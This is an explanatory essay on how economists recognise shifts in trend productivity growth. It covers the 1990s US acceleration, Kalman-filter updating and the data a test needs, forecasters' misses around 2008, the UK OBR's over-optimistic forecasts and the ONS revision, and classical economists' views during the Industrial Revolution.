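Some published research did support Greenspan. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had studied several hundred large firms from 1987 to 1991 and estimated that computers earned a return of about 50% a year after depreciation. They had presented the work at the Federal Reserve. Another study found that information technology made up only about 2% of large firms' tangible assets in 1987 and 8% in 1996, so even very high returns would at first have added little to national productivity.

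The Federal Reserve staff were slow to agree with Greenspan, but their estimates of trend productivity growth eventually rose higher than almost anyone else's. In February 1997 they estimated that productivity had just grown at an annual rate of 2.5%, yet they cut their estimate of the trend from 1.1% to 0.9%, treating the strong growth as temporary. Greenspan replied that the one thing he knew about the official productivity data was "that they are wrong". The staff raised their trend estimate to 1.5% in May 1998, 1.9% in March 1999, 3.0% in February 2000 and 3.5% in August 2000. A recession began seven months later. By December 2001 they expected productivity to grow by only about 1.5% in 2002.

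Greenspan did not foresee that reversal. When the staff reached 3.0%, he said their forecast might well be too low.

His record looks like a mixture of foresight and luck. He identified the right cause several years before most economists did. Two studies published in 2000, by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh and by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, attributed about half of the acceleration to workers having more and better capital, most of it high technology, and much of the rest to improvements in making computers and other information technology. His timing was less impressive, since he made much the same argument in 1992, when it was premature, in 1995, when it was right, and in 2000, when the boom was nearly over. Someone inclined to believe in the technology throughout would have produced the same record. Even so, his 1995 judgement was useful because it helped persuade the committee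 to let unemployment fall further than its models implied it should, and inflation stayed low.

### A new trend or a long boom?

Economists tested for a break once they had a few years of data. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) tested for a break at any date and found significant evidence of one in the mid-1990s, in 1994 for some series and 1997 for others. His data covered durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers, so he could not use them to determine whether productivity had accelerated across the economy. The data also ended in April 2001, and van Norden warned that such tests are unreliable near the end of the data.

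Studies of broader data gave mixed results. Tristan-Pierre Maury and Bertrand Pluyard, using figures up to 2002, found weak evidence of a break in output per hour in the third quarter of 1995. They found no break in output per person during the 1990s.

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, disputed in 2004 that the trend had changed much in the late 1990s. He argued that late 1995 was a low point for productivity growth in the business cycle, so anyone who starts measuring there will find rapid growth afterwards. When he adjusted for the cycle, he found very little improvement between 1995 and 1999.

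The timing and persistence of the acceleration suggest that it was not purely cyclical. Productivity usually grows fastest early in a recovery, but this time it accelerated about five years after the previous recession. Krane found that year-over-year productivity growth never fell below its 1980s average of 1.4% from early 1996 to early 2001. Growth also held up through the 2001 recession and reached 4.8% in 2002, according to the figures available in 2004. Part of the 2002 surge may have been temporary, since Federal Reserve staff thought firms were working their remaining employees harder after layoffs.

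Fair's argument is therefore more plausible for 1995–99 than for the whole period to 2004. If he was right about those years, the forecasters who kept their trend estimates near 1.3% until 1999 mostly judged the trend correctly but underestimated a boom. Greenspan's 1995 announcement would then have been premature.

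## Why does it take years to recognise a new trend?

In both the 1970s and the 1990s, forecasters took about five years to accept that the trend had changed. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Reacting more strongly to each good or bad year would have shortened the delay but caused more false alarms.

Quarterly productivity growth is especially erratic. Kahn and Rich calculated in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that annualised growth in American productivity had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. Annual growth is steadier, but its standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is still about 1.5 percentage points. Edge and colleagues point out that the trend shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were about that size. If the trend rises from 1.5% to 3%, growth in the first year could easily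 be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%. Even growth of exactly 3% would be weak evidence of a new trend, since the old trend would have produced years that good fairly often.

### A rule for updating the trend

Edge and colleagues describe the forecaster's problem with two equations:

growth this year = trend this year + noise

trend this year = trend last year + a random change

The trend here is a random walk, which means it moves in random steps and has no average to return to. The best forecast of the trend in ten years is therefore today's estimate. The noise affects growth for only one year. Forecasters observe only growth, so they must judge how much of each surprise comes from a change in the trend.

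If the noise and the changes in trend both follow a bell curve, the best method is a Kalman filter, a rule that updates the estimate by a fixed fraction of each new surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (actual growth − old estimate)

The fraction λ is the gain. It depends only on φ, the variance of the changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise (the variance is the standard deviation squared):

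λ = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

If the trend hardly ever moves, φ and the gain are close to zero and forecasters should ignore surprises. The gain is close to one if the trend moves far more than the noise, and forecasters should then treat the latest figure as the trend. Edge and colleagues mainly use a gain of 0.115 a year, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. With noise of 1.5 points, the trend would then typically change by about 0.2 points a year.

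Suppose trend productivity growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% and productivity then grows by exactly 3% every year. In the first year, growth exceeds the forecaster's estimate by 1.5 points, so the forecaster raises the estimate by 11.5% of that, or 0.17 points, to 1.67%. The next surprise is 1.33 points and raises the estimate to 1.83%. The remaining gap shrinks by 11.5% a year, so after n years the forecaster has absorbed 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the shift. That is 46% after five years and 71% after ten, when the estimate is still only about 2.6%.

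Edge and colleagues also tried a lower and a higher gain. The last column below shows the typical error that noise of 1.5 points would cause in the estimate if the trend never changed.

| Gain | Absorbed after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Typical error with a constant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 8% | 33% | 56% | 0.3 points |
| 0.115 | 12% | 46% | 71% | 0.4 points |
| 0.219 | 22% | 71% | 92% | 0.5 points |

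Forecasters can roughly halve the delay by using the highest gain, but their estimates will then fluctuate by about half a percentage point even when the trend has not changed.

Edge and colleagues tested whether forecasters behaved like this by applying the rule to the productivity figures available each January. From 1995 to 2004 the rule's estimate rose by 1.3 points, while the published forecasts of CBO, the CEA and the SPF rose by 0.9 to 1.0 points. The rule's estimate also dipped in 1997 and 2002, as the SPF's forecast did. A gain of about 0.10 matched the SPF best. Between 1970 and 1980 the rule's estimate fell by 1.2 points and the CEA's forecast by 1.3, although the CEA made its first cut in 1974, before the rule would have. The match is impressive because the forecasters used many different methods, while the rule used only past productivity growth.

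Forecasters adjusted fully in about five years, whereas the rule absorbs only 46% of a shift in that time. They were faster because the early figures exaggerated both changes. Output per hour fell sharply in 1974, and the first official estimate for 2000 showed productivity growing by 4.4%, well above the new trend. If growth had moved smoothly to its new rate, forecasters would probably have taken longer to recognise the change.

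The right gain, which determines how strongly economists should react to a surprise, was still very uncertain after half a century of postwar statistics. Edge and colleagues derived theirs from a study of GDP by James Stock and Mark Watson, whose estimate implied a gain of 0.03 a quarter, or about 0.115 a year. Another study implied almost twice as much, 0.22 a year. Thomas Laubach and John Williams estimated the gain with a 90% confidence interval that included zero, so they could not rule out a trend that never changes. All these studies used revised data. The first published figures are less reliable, so the best gain for someone using them is probably lower.

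The rule also assumes that the trend changes often and by small amounts, but French (2001) found that changes in the trend of American TFP growth are rare and sometimes large, with 1973 an extreme case. With a gain of 0.115, a jump of 1.5 points in one year would be about eight times the typical change, which is practically impossible if changes follow a bell curve. French thought a model with occasional sudden switches would fit the data better.

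The assumption matters most for very large breaks. If growth jumped from 2% to 10%, a forecaster using the rule would raise their estimate to only 2.9% after a year. But almost any forecaster would abandon the rule, because a surprise of 8 points is far too large to be ordinary noise.

### How many years of data does a test need?

Economists can test for a new trend instead of updating an estimate every year. They check whether growth since some date differs from its old average by more than chance would explain. The test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size if one has occurred. A test with low power will often fail to reject "no change" (a null result) even though the trend has shifted.

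A simple case shows roughly how much data a test needs. Suppose economists know the old average growth rate, and the trend then shifts by δ. Each year's growth also includes noise that is independent from year to year, with standard deviation σ. Over n years the noise partly cancels, so the average growth rate has a standard error of σ/√n.

At the usual 5% significance level, economists report a change if the new average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 5% of the time. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

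δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

Solving for the number of years gives

n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

If the shift in growth and the noise are each 1.5 points, the test needs about eight years of data to detect the shift reliably. It would detect the shift only about 40% of the time after three years and about 60% after five. Failing to detect a shift a few years after a suspected break is therefore weak evidence that growth has not changed.

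| Shift in trend growth | Years needed, with noise of 1.5 points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 71 |
| 1 point | 18 |
| 1.5 points | 8 |
| 3 points | 2 |
| 8 points | 1 |

Halving the size of the shift quadruples the number of years needed to recognise it, because the formula squares the ratio of noise to shift. A break of half a percentage point could go unrecognised for a working lifetime. A jump of 8 points would be obvious from the first annual figure, because it is more than five times the usual noise.

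Very large breaks are therefore easy to recognise once they have begun, but not necessarily easier to anticipate. The test uses growth figures from after the break, so it cannot show whether earlier data would contain a warning. A single extraordinary year could also be a rebound, so it does not establish that the new growth rate will last.

Most of the formula's assumptions make the wait look shorter than it would be in practice. If economists have to estimate the old average from twenty years of data, the wait rises from eight years to about thirteen. The business cycle also makes noise persist from one year to the next. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimate that about 40% of a cyclical movement in annual labour productivity growth carries over into the following year. Persistence that strong would by itself raise the wait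 from eight years to about fifteen. Economists need even stronger evidence if they don't know when the break happened and have to search for the most likely date.

Van Norden's simulations with Canadian data gave more encouraging results. A test designed to find recent breaks detected a lasting change of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time.

Forecasters can revise their estimates of trend growth gradually as evidence accumulates, without waiting for a statistically significant result. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.115 would have moved them 62% of the way to the new trend after eight years.

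### Revised data and hindsight

Estimates of a past trend change for two reasons. Statisticians revise the figures, and later growth makes it clearer whether earlier growth was temporary.

Revisions were unusually important in the 1990s. In January 1997 the official estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.7%. A year later it was 1.3%, and by January 1999 it was 2.5%. The figures available to forecasters in early 1997 showed productivity growing more slowly in 1995 and 1996 than over the previous twenty years.

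When Edge and colleagues reran their rule on the data as revised by 2004, the estimate for 1997 was 1.7%, compared with 1.0% on the data available at the time. The estimate on revised data then rose only to 1.9% by 2000. Better data would have kept forecasters from becoming too pessimistic, but it would not have revealed the acceleration much sooner.

In late 1999, statisticians also changed how they measured output. The new methods raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 but by only 0.2 points for 1995–98, which made the acceleration look slightly smaller. Even so, respondents to a special SPF question that autumn said the revision had raised their estimates of long-run growth by about 0.2 points on average.

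Some estimates change long after the event. Goto and colleagues followed CBO's estimates of potential TFP growth in four particular years.

| Year | CBO's early estimate | CBO's estimates after the 2021 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.3% | 2.6% to 2.7% |
| 2000 | 1.3% | 1.5% to 2.0% |
| 2008 | 1.2% | −0.6% to −0.4% |
| 2010 | 1.2% | about 3.0% |

New source data cannot explain the change for 2010, because the official estimate of that year's actual TFP growth stayed near 3%. CBO first treated most of that growth as a recovery from the recession and later counted it as growth in potential. A potential growth rate that goes from below zero to 3% in two years is hard to interpret as a trend, so CBO may have changed its method more than its view of the economy.

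To compare the roles of data revisions and hindsight, Goto and colleagues built a model that separates trend, business cycle and measurement error. They used successive editions of the data on total factor productivity, published from 1995 to 2022, and on output per hour, published from 1968 to 2023. The first and last estimates of annual growth in output per hour typically differed by about one percentage point. The model gives more weight to later editions, so it can't estimate a year's trend well until several years later.

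They then measured how much the uncertainty about a year's trend falls as data arrive. Once statisticians have published and fully revised the figures for that year, 78% of the original uncertainty remains for TFP and 67% for labour productivity. After about twelve more years of growth data, 36% and 26% remain. These percentages refer to variances, which shrink faster than margins of error, so the margin of error is still more than half its original width.

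Faster and more accurate statistics would therefore help forecasters somewhat, but they would learn more about today's trend from growth in later years. Goto and colleagues also found that estimates made at the time showed shifts a few years late and sometimes suggested false changes around recessions. Their estimates mostly settled within five years, so the model cannot explain why CBO revised some of its estimates a decade or more later.

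The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) isolates the effect of hindsight in another way, using a model that estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. With data through 2025, the boom of the late 1990s is clear. With data only through the end of 1997, the probability is rising but far from conclusive. Both estimates use today's revised figures, so revisions cannot account for the difference.

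### Looking for the trend in wages and spending

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the New York Federal Reserve, tried to recognise new trends sooner by combining productivity data with data on pay and consumption. In standard growth theory, workers who produce more per hour eventually earn more per hour, and households eventually spend more. Output per hour, real pay per hour and consumption relative to hours worked should therefore follow the same long-run trend, even if they fluctuate differently in the short run. If all three speed up together, the change is less likely to be noise than if productivity speeds up alone.

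Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, combined these series in a regime-switching model, adding hours worked to help separate the trend from the business cycle. The model assumes that trend growth has only two possible rates, about 1.3% and 2.9% a year in a later version, and occasionally jumps between them. It estimates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime. Unlike the Kalman filter, it allows for sudden breaks, so its estimate of the trend can switch almost completely from one rate to the other within a year or two.

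In Kahn and Rich's model, which used productivity, hours worked, wages and spending, the probability of high growth was 0.69 with data to the end of 1998. It passed 0.9 with data to early 1999 and 0.95 with data to the end of that year. Without wages and spending, the probability was still about one-half in 2002.

They used revised data and fitted the model to the whole period, so this was not quite a real-time test. In 2006 they repeated the exercise with the figures available each August and got a similar result. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it almost matched the estimate made with hindsight. CBO, the CEA and the SPF made a large part of their adjustment in early 2000, so the model might have helped them adjust about a year earlier.

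Kahn and Rich changed their estimate of how quickly their model would have detected the acceleration. In January 2003 they wrote that it would have done so within two years, and in a version from October that year, within one quarter. Van Norden reports that the 2007 journal version put the delay at about six quarters. The delay depends on when the acceleration began. The model dates the start to 1997 or 1998, but many other economists date it to the end of 1995, in which case detection in early 1999 would have taken more than three years.

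The extra series also produced false alarms. The probability of high growth reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but with hindsight it was 0.10 or less each time. These false alarms tended to come during recoveries from recession, and the one in 1992 coincided with Greenspan's premature optimism about computers.

Financial markets gave little early warning, even though investors try to look ahead. Kahn and Rich tried adding share prices to the model and found them too volatile to help. Edge and colleagues calculated that long-term interest rates would have risen markedly within a few years if people had recognised a faster trend immediately. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds rose only gradually in the late 1990s, which suggests that investors too were learning slowly, though government borrowing and the business cycle also affect interest rates.

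### The model's reversals after 2005

The slowdown of the mid-2000s was a harder test, because Kahn and Rich were publishing results while it happened. In mid-2005, weak growth in real pay raised their model's estimated probability of a return to low growth. Statisticians later revised pay growth upward, and by November 2006 the probability had fallen below 0.05. Kahn and Rich called the earlier signal a "false alarm" and expected productivity to keep growing by nearly 3% a year.

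Between June and August 2007, statisticians lowered their estimates of productivity growth for the previous three years, and the model's result reversed to indicate that a slowdown had begun in 2004. The result became less certain again after productivity appeared to grow by more than 6% in 2009. In August 2011 another revision lowered estimated growth over three years by more than half a percentage point a year, and the probability of low growth rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. Kahn and Rich (2011) concluded in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that the economy had very likely been in the low-growth regime since 2004.

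Van Norden followed how estimates for the first quarter of 2006 changed over time. The estimated probability that trend growth was low in that quarter was well under 10% in September 2006, well over 95% in December 2008 and under 60% in March 2010. Later versions of the model date the slowdown to about the beginning of 2005, so the signal that Kahn and Rich dismissed was probably correct.

Kahn and Rich later described this episode more favourably. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), they and a colleague wrote that the model had detected both the 1997 and 2005 shifts within about two years. They based this on data from each August between 2005 and 2008, which leaves out the November 2006 result that confidently rejected a slowdown and the renewed doubts after 2009. They acknowledged that other early signals had proved false, mostly around major turning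 points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

The model has remained sensitive to data revisions. Until August 2024 it indicated that productivity growth was still low. That September, statisticians raised their estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, with somewhat larger upward revisions for pay and consumption. With the revised data and one more quarter of figures, the estimated probability of high growth rose to 41%. A modest revision can have such a large effect because the model distinguishes between two growth rates only about 1.6 percentage points apart.

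Van Norden objected that in Kahn and Rich's model, any acceleration after the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s has to be a return to the pattern of the 1960s. They also calculated the probabilities as if they knew the model's parameters exactly, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Having only two regimes would be a serious problem if growth moved far outside its postwar range. If productivity began growing by 10% a year, the model would probably put the chance of being in the high-growth regime close to 100% almost immediately. But its long-run forecast would still be about 3% or less, because it has no faster regime to switch to.

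## What did forecasters miss in 2008 and in the slow decade around it?

In December 2007 the American economy entered what was then its deepest recession since the Second World War, as falling house prices led to a worldwide banking crisis. Forecasters did not expect the recession, and they then expected output to return to its old path, which it never did. They had also overlooked a slowdown in American productivity growth that began around 2005. Only the slowdown was a break in the growth rate, and the recession and weak recovery hid it for years.

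### How often do forecasters predict a recession?

Forecasters' failure to predict the 2008 recession was typical. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared actual GDP growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with the IMF's forecasts and the average private forecasts that Consensus Economics publishes each month. They counted any calendar year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gave them 153 recessions, about 12% of the country-years in their sample.

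| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions predicted, private (of 153) | Recessions predicted, IMF (of 153) | False alarms, private (of 1,153 other years) | False alarms, IMF (of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 27 |

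Forecasters usually noticed trouble before they predicted a recession. By October of the year before a recession, private forecasters had lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by nearly enough. On average they still overestimated growth by 4.8 percentage points, down from 5.9 points in April.

Forecasters raised few false alarms, mainly because they seldom predicted recessions. Private forecasters predicted 13 recessions in April of the year before each was due, and eight of them did not happen.

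Forecasters also missed booms. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and found 175 of them. Forecasts for those years started close to the average and rose slowly. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

The missed booms count against the popular explanation that forecasters are paid to be optimistic. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, quote the private forecaster Gary Shilling: "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." Forecasters paid to be optimistic would have no reason to underestimate a boom. IMF staff also have different incentives from bank economists, yet the correlation between their errors and those of private forecasters was above 0.9.

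Forecasters may instead stay close to one another. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries in which the previous month's average forecast strongly influenced individual forecasters. Nordhaus suggested another reason in 1987, arguing that people break good or bad news to themselves slowly. If forecasters took in all news at once, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. An and colleagues found that when private forecasters changed a forecast by one point between October and April, they typically moved it another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. For the IMF, the figure was 0.21 points.

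### What forecasters expected for 2008 and 2009

Ahir and Loungani counted 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009 in the countries they studied. Private forecasters had predicted none of them by September of the year before. For the 2009 recessions, that was September 2008, the month the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

In January 2008, private forecasters expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%. In October 2008, the IMF still expected the world economy to grow by 3% in 2009. World output fell slightly that year.

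The New York Federal Reserve examined its own errors in unusual detail in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011). In October 2007, the bank's staff expected GDP to grow by 2.6% during 2008. GDP fell by 3.3%, according to the figures available in 2011, so the forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high. Between 1986 and 2006, forecasts made that far ahead had come within 1.3 points of the outcome about 70% of the time.

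Part of that error reflects later data revisions, because the first official estimates showed only a mild fall in GDP. The unemployment rate is barely revised, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people, compared with a usual error of 0.7 points.

A forecaster can miss a recession and still warn that one is possible. Potter therefore also checked the probability the staff had given to a recession as deep as the actual one, in which output fell about 5% over the four worst quarters. It did not rise above 15% until the autumn of 2008. He still thought the staff had taken the risk of a severe downturn somewhat more seriously in April 2008 than respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters had.

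Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the New York Fed, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. When the staff took this into account, they raised their estimated probability of such a deep recession to about one-half.

Interest-rate policy reflected the same optimism. The Federal Reserve left its interest rate at 2% on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. According to BloombergQuint's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession*, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told colleagues there was no longer any real doubt that the economy was in recession, but he expected only "a period of quite slow growth". Bernanke later wrote that leaving the rate unchanged "was almost certainly a mistake", according to the AIER, an American economic research institute.

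Potter identified three failures in the staff's analysis:

- They had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall in prices.
- They had paid too little attention to the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient.
- They had underestimated how much trouble in banking would harm the rest of the economy, and how much the weaker economy would then harm the banks.

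He thought complacency had done more damage than any of these. Recessions had been rare and mild since the mid-1980s, a period economists call the Great Moderation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) examined how two decades of calm had made such a deep recession look nearly impossible. A forecaster who estimates risk from twenty quiet years will give very little probability to anything worse than what happened in them.

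The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a similar conclusion in 2011, blaming groupthink and a widespread belief among staff that a major financial crisis was unlikely in a large advanced economy. In 2014 it reported that IMF and private forecasters were about equally accurate, and that both significantly overestimated growth during regional and global recessions.

### The rebound that did not come

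Forecasters had good reason to expect a quick recovery. Loungani and Trehan found that recoveries had been much easier to predict than recessions. Across 26 industrial countries, growth in recovery years averaged 2.0%, and forecasts made in April of the year before averaged 2.1%. Forecasters did not need to know much about the particular recession, because most recessions lasted less than a year and they could assume that growth would soon return to normal.

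Loungani and Trehan warned that this assumption would fail in a longer recession. It had failed in Britain in 1991 and 1992, when forecasters did not recognise until the middle of the second year that the recession was continuing. It failed differently after 2009, when growth resumed but most rich economies did not make up the output they had lost.

According to the AIER, the Federal Reserve's staff had recognised a major recession by December 2008 but were already too optimistic about the recovery. The economists Lansing and Pyle found that the committee that sets interest rates also consistently overestimated the speed of the recovery that began in June 2009, according to a summary of their research in Financial Advisor, a trade magazine. Potter reported that the New York Fed's forecasts for 2010 were quite accurate but that growth then disappointed in 2011.

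Some of this optimism was avoidable. The New York Fed's *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) compares real-time forecasts from the bank's model of the whole economy with other forecasts. After the recession, the model was about as accurate as private forecasters, and its GDP growth forecasts were considerably more accurate than the median forecast of the Federal Reserve's policymakers.

Forecasters abroad did no better. Ahir and Loungani counted another 26 recessions between 2010 and 2012. By September 2009, forecasters were predicting recessions in eight countries for 2010, and they were right about three. The recessions of 2011 and 2012 again came largely as a surprise. The IMF repeatedly cut its forecasts of world growth in the first half of the 2010s, as growth failed to pick up when expected.

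CBO gradually reduced its estimates of how much the American economy could produce. By 2014 its projection of potential output in 2017 was about 7% lower than the one it had made in 2007. It attributed most of the reduction to reassessing trends already under way before the recession, and a smaller part to the recession and weak recovery.

### A slowdown that began before the crisis

Economists took several years to separate the productivity slowdown from the recession. Kahn and Rich were not confident of the slowdown until 2011, when they dated its start to 2004. In 2014 John Fernald, then at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, gave a similar date. CBO now places the start in 2006.

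Fernald argued that the timing ruled out the crisis as the original cause. He found the slowdown mainly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. This suggested that the gains from computers and the internet, which had raised growth since the mid-1990s, had begun to run out. The crisis may still have worsened the slowdown, since firms that cannot borrow or sell much tend to invest less in equipment and research.

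A slowdown of this kind is almost impossible to see at first. If annual growth fell by one percentage point at the start of 2006, output would be only about 2% below its old path by the end of 2007, but about 11% below it by the end of 2017. Anyone looking at the data in 2012 would naturally have blamed the recession for the whole gap.

The mistake affected forecasts of the recovery too. Forecasters who expected output to return to its pre-crisis path were extrapolating from a growth rate that had probably already ended. Even a full recovery from the recession would have left output below that path.

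### Britain's productivity forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the UK government's official forecasts since 2010, is the clearest example of repeated over-optimism. British output per hour grew by about 2.2% a year before the financial crisis and, on the figures available until 2026, by only about 0.5% a year afterwards. The OBR kept forecasting a return to faster growth.

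| OBR forecast | Trend productivity growth |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | about 2.2% a year by the end of the decade |
| March 2016 | 1.4% in 2016, rising to 2.0% in 2019 and 2020 |
| November 2017 | rising to 1.2% at the end of the forecast |
| March 2025 | about 1.25% in the medium term |
| November 2025 | 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030 |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from City AM, a London business newspaper. In the first forecast, growth returned to its pre-crisis average. The OBR made a second cut later in 2016 and its largest, of about 0.6 points, in November 2017. Even then, its 2018 long-term projections assumed that growth would climb back to 2.0% a year from 2030–31.

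*Trend setters* (2025), by the Resolution Foundation think tank, explains that the OBR later settled on a rate roughly halfway between the pre-crisis and post-crisis averages. This was a compromise between treating the weak years as an exception and treating them as the new norm. The rate was still higher than most other forecasters' estimates, including the Bank of England's, and far above the 0.1% a year recorded in official data since the pandemic.

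The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, based on its March 2025 forecast, acknowledged that successive forecasts had "proven to be too optimistic". It considered one scenario in which the recent weakness persisted and another in which the weakness was temporary and growth soon made up for it. Eight months later the OBR moved towards the first scenario. It also cut its forecast of GDP growth in 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4%, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

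In September 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised its estimates of average working hours, which it had previously based on a single household survey. The new estimates combine several sources and show that people worked fewer hours than statisticians had thought, so each hour must have produced more. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) reports that productivity grew by 1.0% a year from 2007 to 2019 on the new figures, twice the earlier estimate. Average weekly hours fell by about 5% between 2007 and 2024, whereas the old figures showed a 1% rise.

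Jessop (2026), in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, reports that growth from 2009 to 2019 was 1.3% a year on the new method and 0.7% on the old one. This period leaves out the worst of the recession. The slowdown after 2008 is still visible on the new method, but it is much smaller.

The revision makes the errors in the OBR's past productivity forecasts smaller, though forecasts of 2% or more were still too high. The errors in its GDP forecasts are unchanged, because the ONS lowered its estimate of hours worked but did not revise output. The revision also suggests that the OBR's most recent cut may have gone too far. After being too optimistic for most of its existence, the OBR lowered its forecast for productivity growth to 1.0%, and less than a year later new data put average productivity growth since the crisis at or above that rate.

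The new data could also affect estimates of when the British slowdown began. Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a blog post, fitted a trend with a single break to the old figures and placed the break in 2005. That would match the American timing and mean Britain's slowdown also began before the crisis. But the estimate depends on figures for hours worked that the ONS has since revised.

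### Could forecasters have done better?

The OBR defends its record in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) by describing its forecasts as the middle of a range of possible outcomes, assuming no new shocks. It regards shocks as inevitable and often large, but says nobody can predict them. CBO also aims for the middle of the range.

If output falls in only 12% of years, a forecaster who always gives the most likely outcome will rarely predict a fall more than a year ahead. Missing 148 of 153 recessions is therefore consistent with competent forecasting, as long as the forecaster also gives a reasonable probability to a recession. The low probability the New York Fed gave to a deep downturn in 2008 was a more serious failure than its forecast of 2.6% growth.

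Governments can also prepare for a shock without predicting it. Potter gives the example of 2009, when American regulators tested large banks to see whether each had enough capital to keep lending through a recession longer and deeper than most forecasters expected.

It is harder to accept that the crisis was unpredictable in principle. An and colleagues repeated their analysis without the recessions that followed currency or debt crises and got very similar results. Forecasters miss ordinary recessions too, so the difficulty of predicting such crises cannot be the main reason for their poor record. In a later speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter said that "numerous signals" had been available before 2008. But signals are easier to pick out in hindsight, and judging how useful they were would also require counting the times when similar signals appeared and no crisis followed.

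The defence fails for the years after 2009. A forecast in the middle of the range should turn out too low about as often as too high, but forecasters were too optimistic year after year. Even forecasters who learn well make a run of errors in the same direction after missing a break, so these errors do not by themselves prove poor forecasting.

The updating rule that matched American forecasters in the 1970s and 1990s is therefore a fairer standard for the OBR. Under that rule, a forecaster closes 11.5% of the gap between their estimate and actual growth each year. A forecaster who started with an estimate of 2.2% in 2009 and saw productivity grow by 0.5% a year would have reached about 1.2% after seven years, in early 2016. The OBR was still forecasting a return to 2.0% then, and did not cut its forecast to 1.2% until November 2017. Even if productivity had grown by 1.0% a year, as the new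 data suggest, the rule would have given about 1.5% by early 2016.

The comparison is rough, because British growth was uneven and the 11.5% comes from American data. Still, it suggests that the OBR was nearly two years slower than a simple rule that used only past productivity growth. Unlike the rule, the OBR's forecasters distinguished between a slump and a new trend, and for years they judged the weakness temporary.

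## Could anyone have forecast the Industrial Revolution?

The breaks since 1973 changed growth by a percentage point or two, in countries where statisticians already measured output. The Industrial Revolution, Britain's move to machines, factories and coal from about 1760, was a much larger change, and there were no official forecasters at the time. Britain held its first census in 1801 and published no official estimates of national income until the 1940s. But economists during the Industrial Revolution wrote about how long growth could last, and historians have since estimated the figures a forecaster would have needed.

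### What economists expected at the time

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Smith expected trade and the division of labour to keep raising output until a country had all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed. He thought perhaps no country had yet reached that point. He also recognised an earlier acceleration in hindsight, writing that England produced much more than it had in 1660, although every five years or so someone had published a book to prove that the nation was in decline.

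Thomas Malthus was gloomier, arguing in 1798 that an unchecked population would double every twenty-five years, while food production could at best grow by a fixed amount in each period. Higher wages would lead to more children, and more workers would bring wages down again.

In 1817, about thirty years after Britain's cotton mills began using steam power, David Ricardo published a theory of the economy based on the shortage of land. He argued that as population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer land, which makes food more expensive. Employers must then pay higher money wages to keep workers alive, which reduces profits. Ricardo assumed that only profits were saved, so as profits fell, investment and growth would eventually stop, a condition he called the stationary state. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, the classical economists accepted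 that trade and technical progress might postpone the stationary state but thought it inevitable.

John Stuart Mill still expected a stationary state in 1848, when Britain had thousands of miles of railway. He thought profits in rich countries were barely high enough to keep people saving. Historians disagree about how literally these writers meant the idea, and some think they regarded the stationary state as very distant. But none of the four predicted that income per person would keep rising for the next two centuries.

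Malthus and Ricardo's theory described the past well. The historian Wrigley (2003) uses "organic economies" to mean those that obtained almost all their materials from plants and animals, so that the productivity of land limited what they could make. According to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education article about his work, he thinks earlier industrial advances had ended much as Malthus and Ricardo described.

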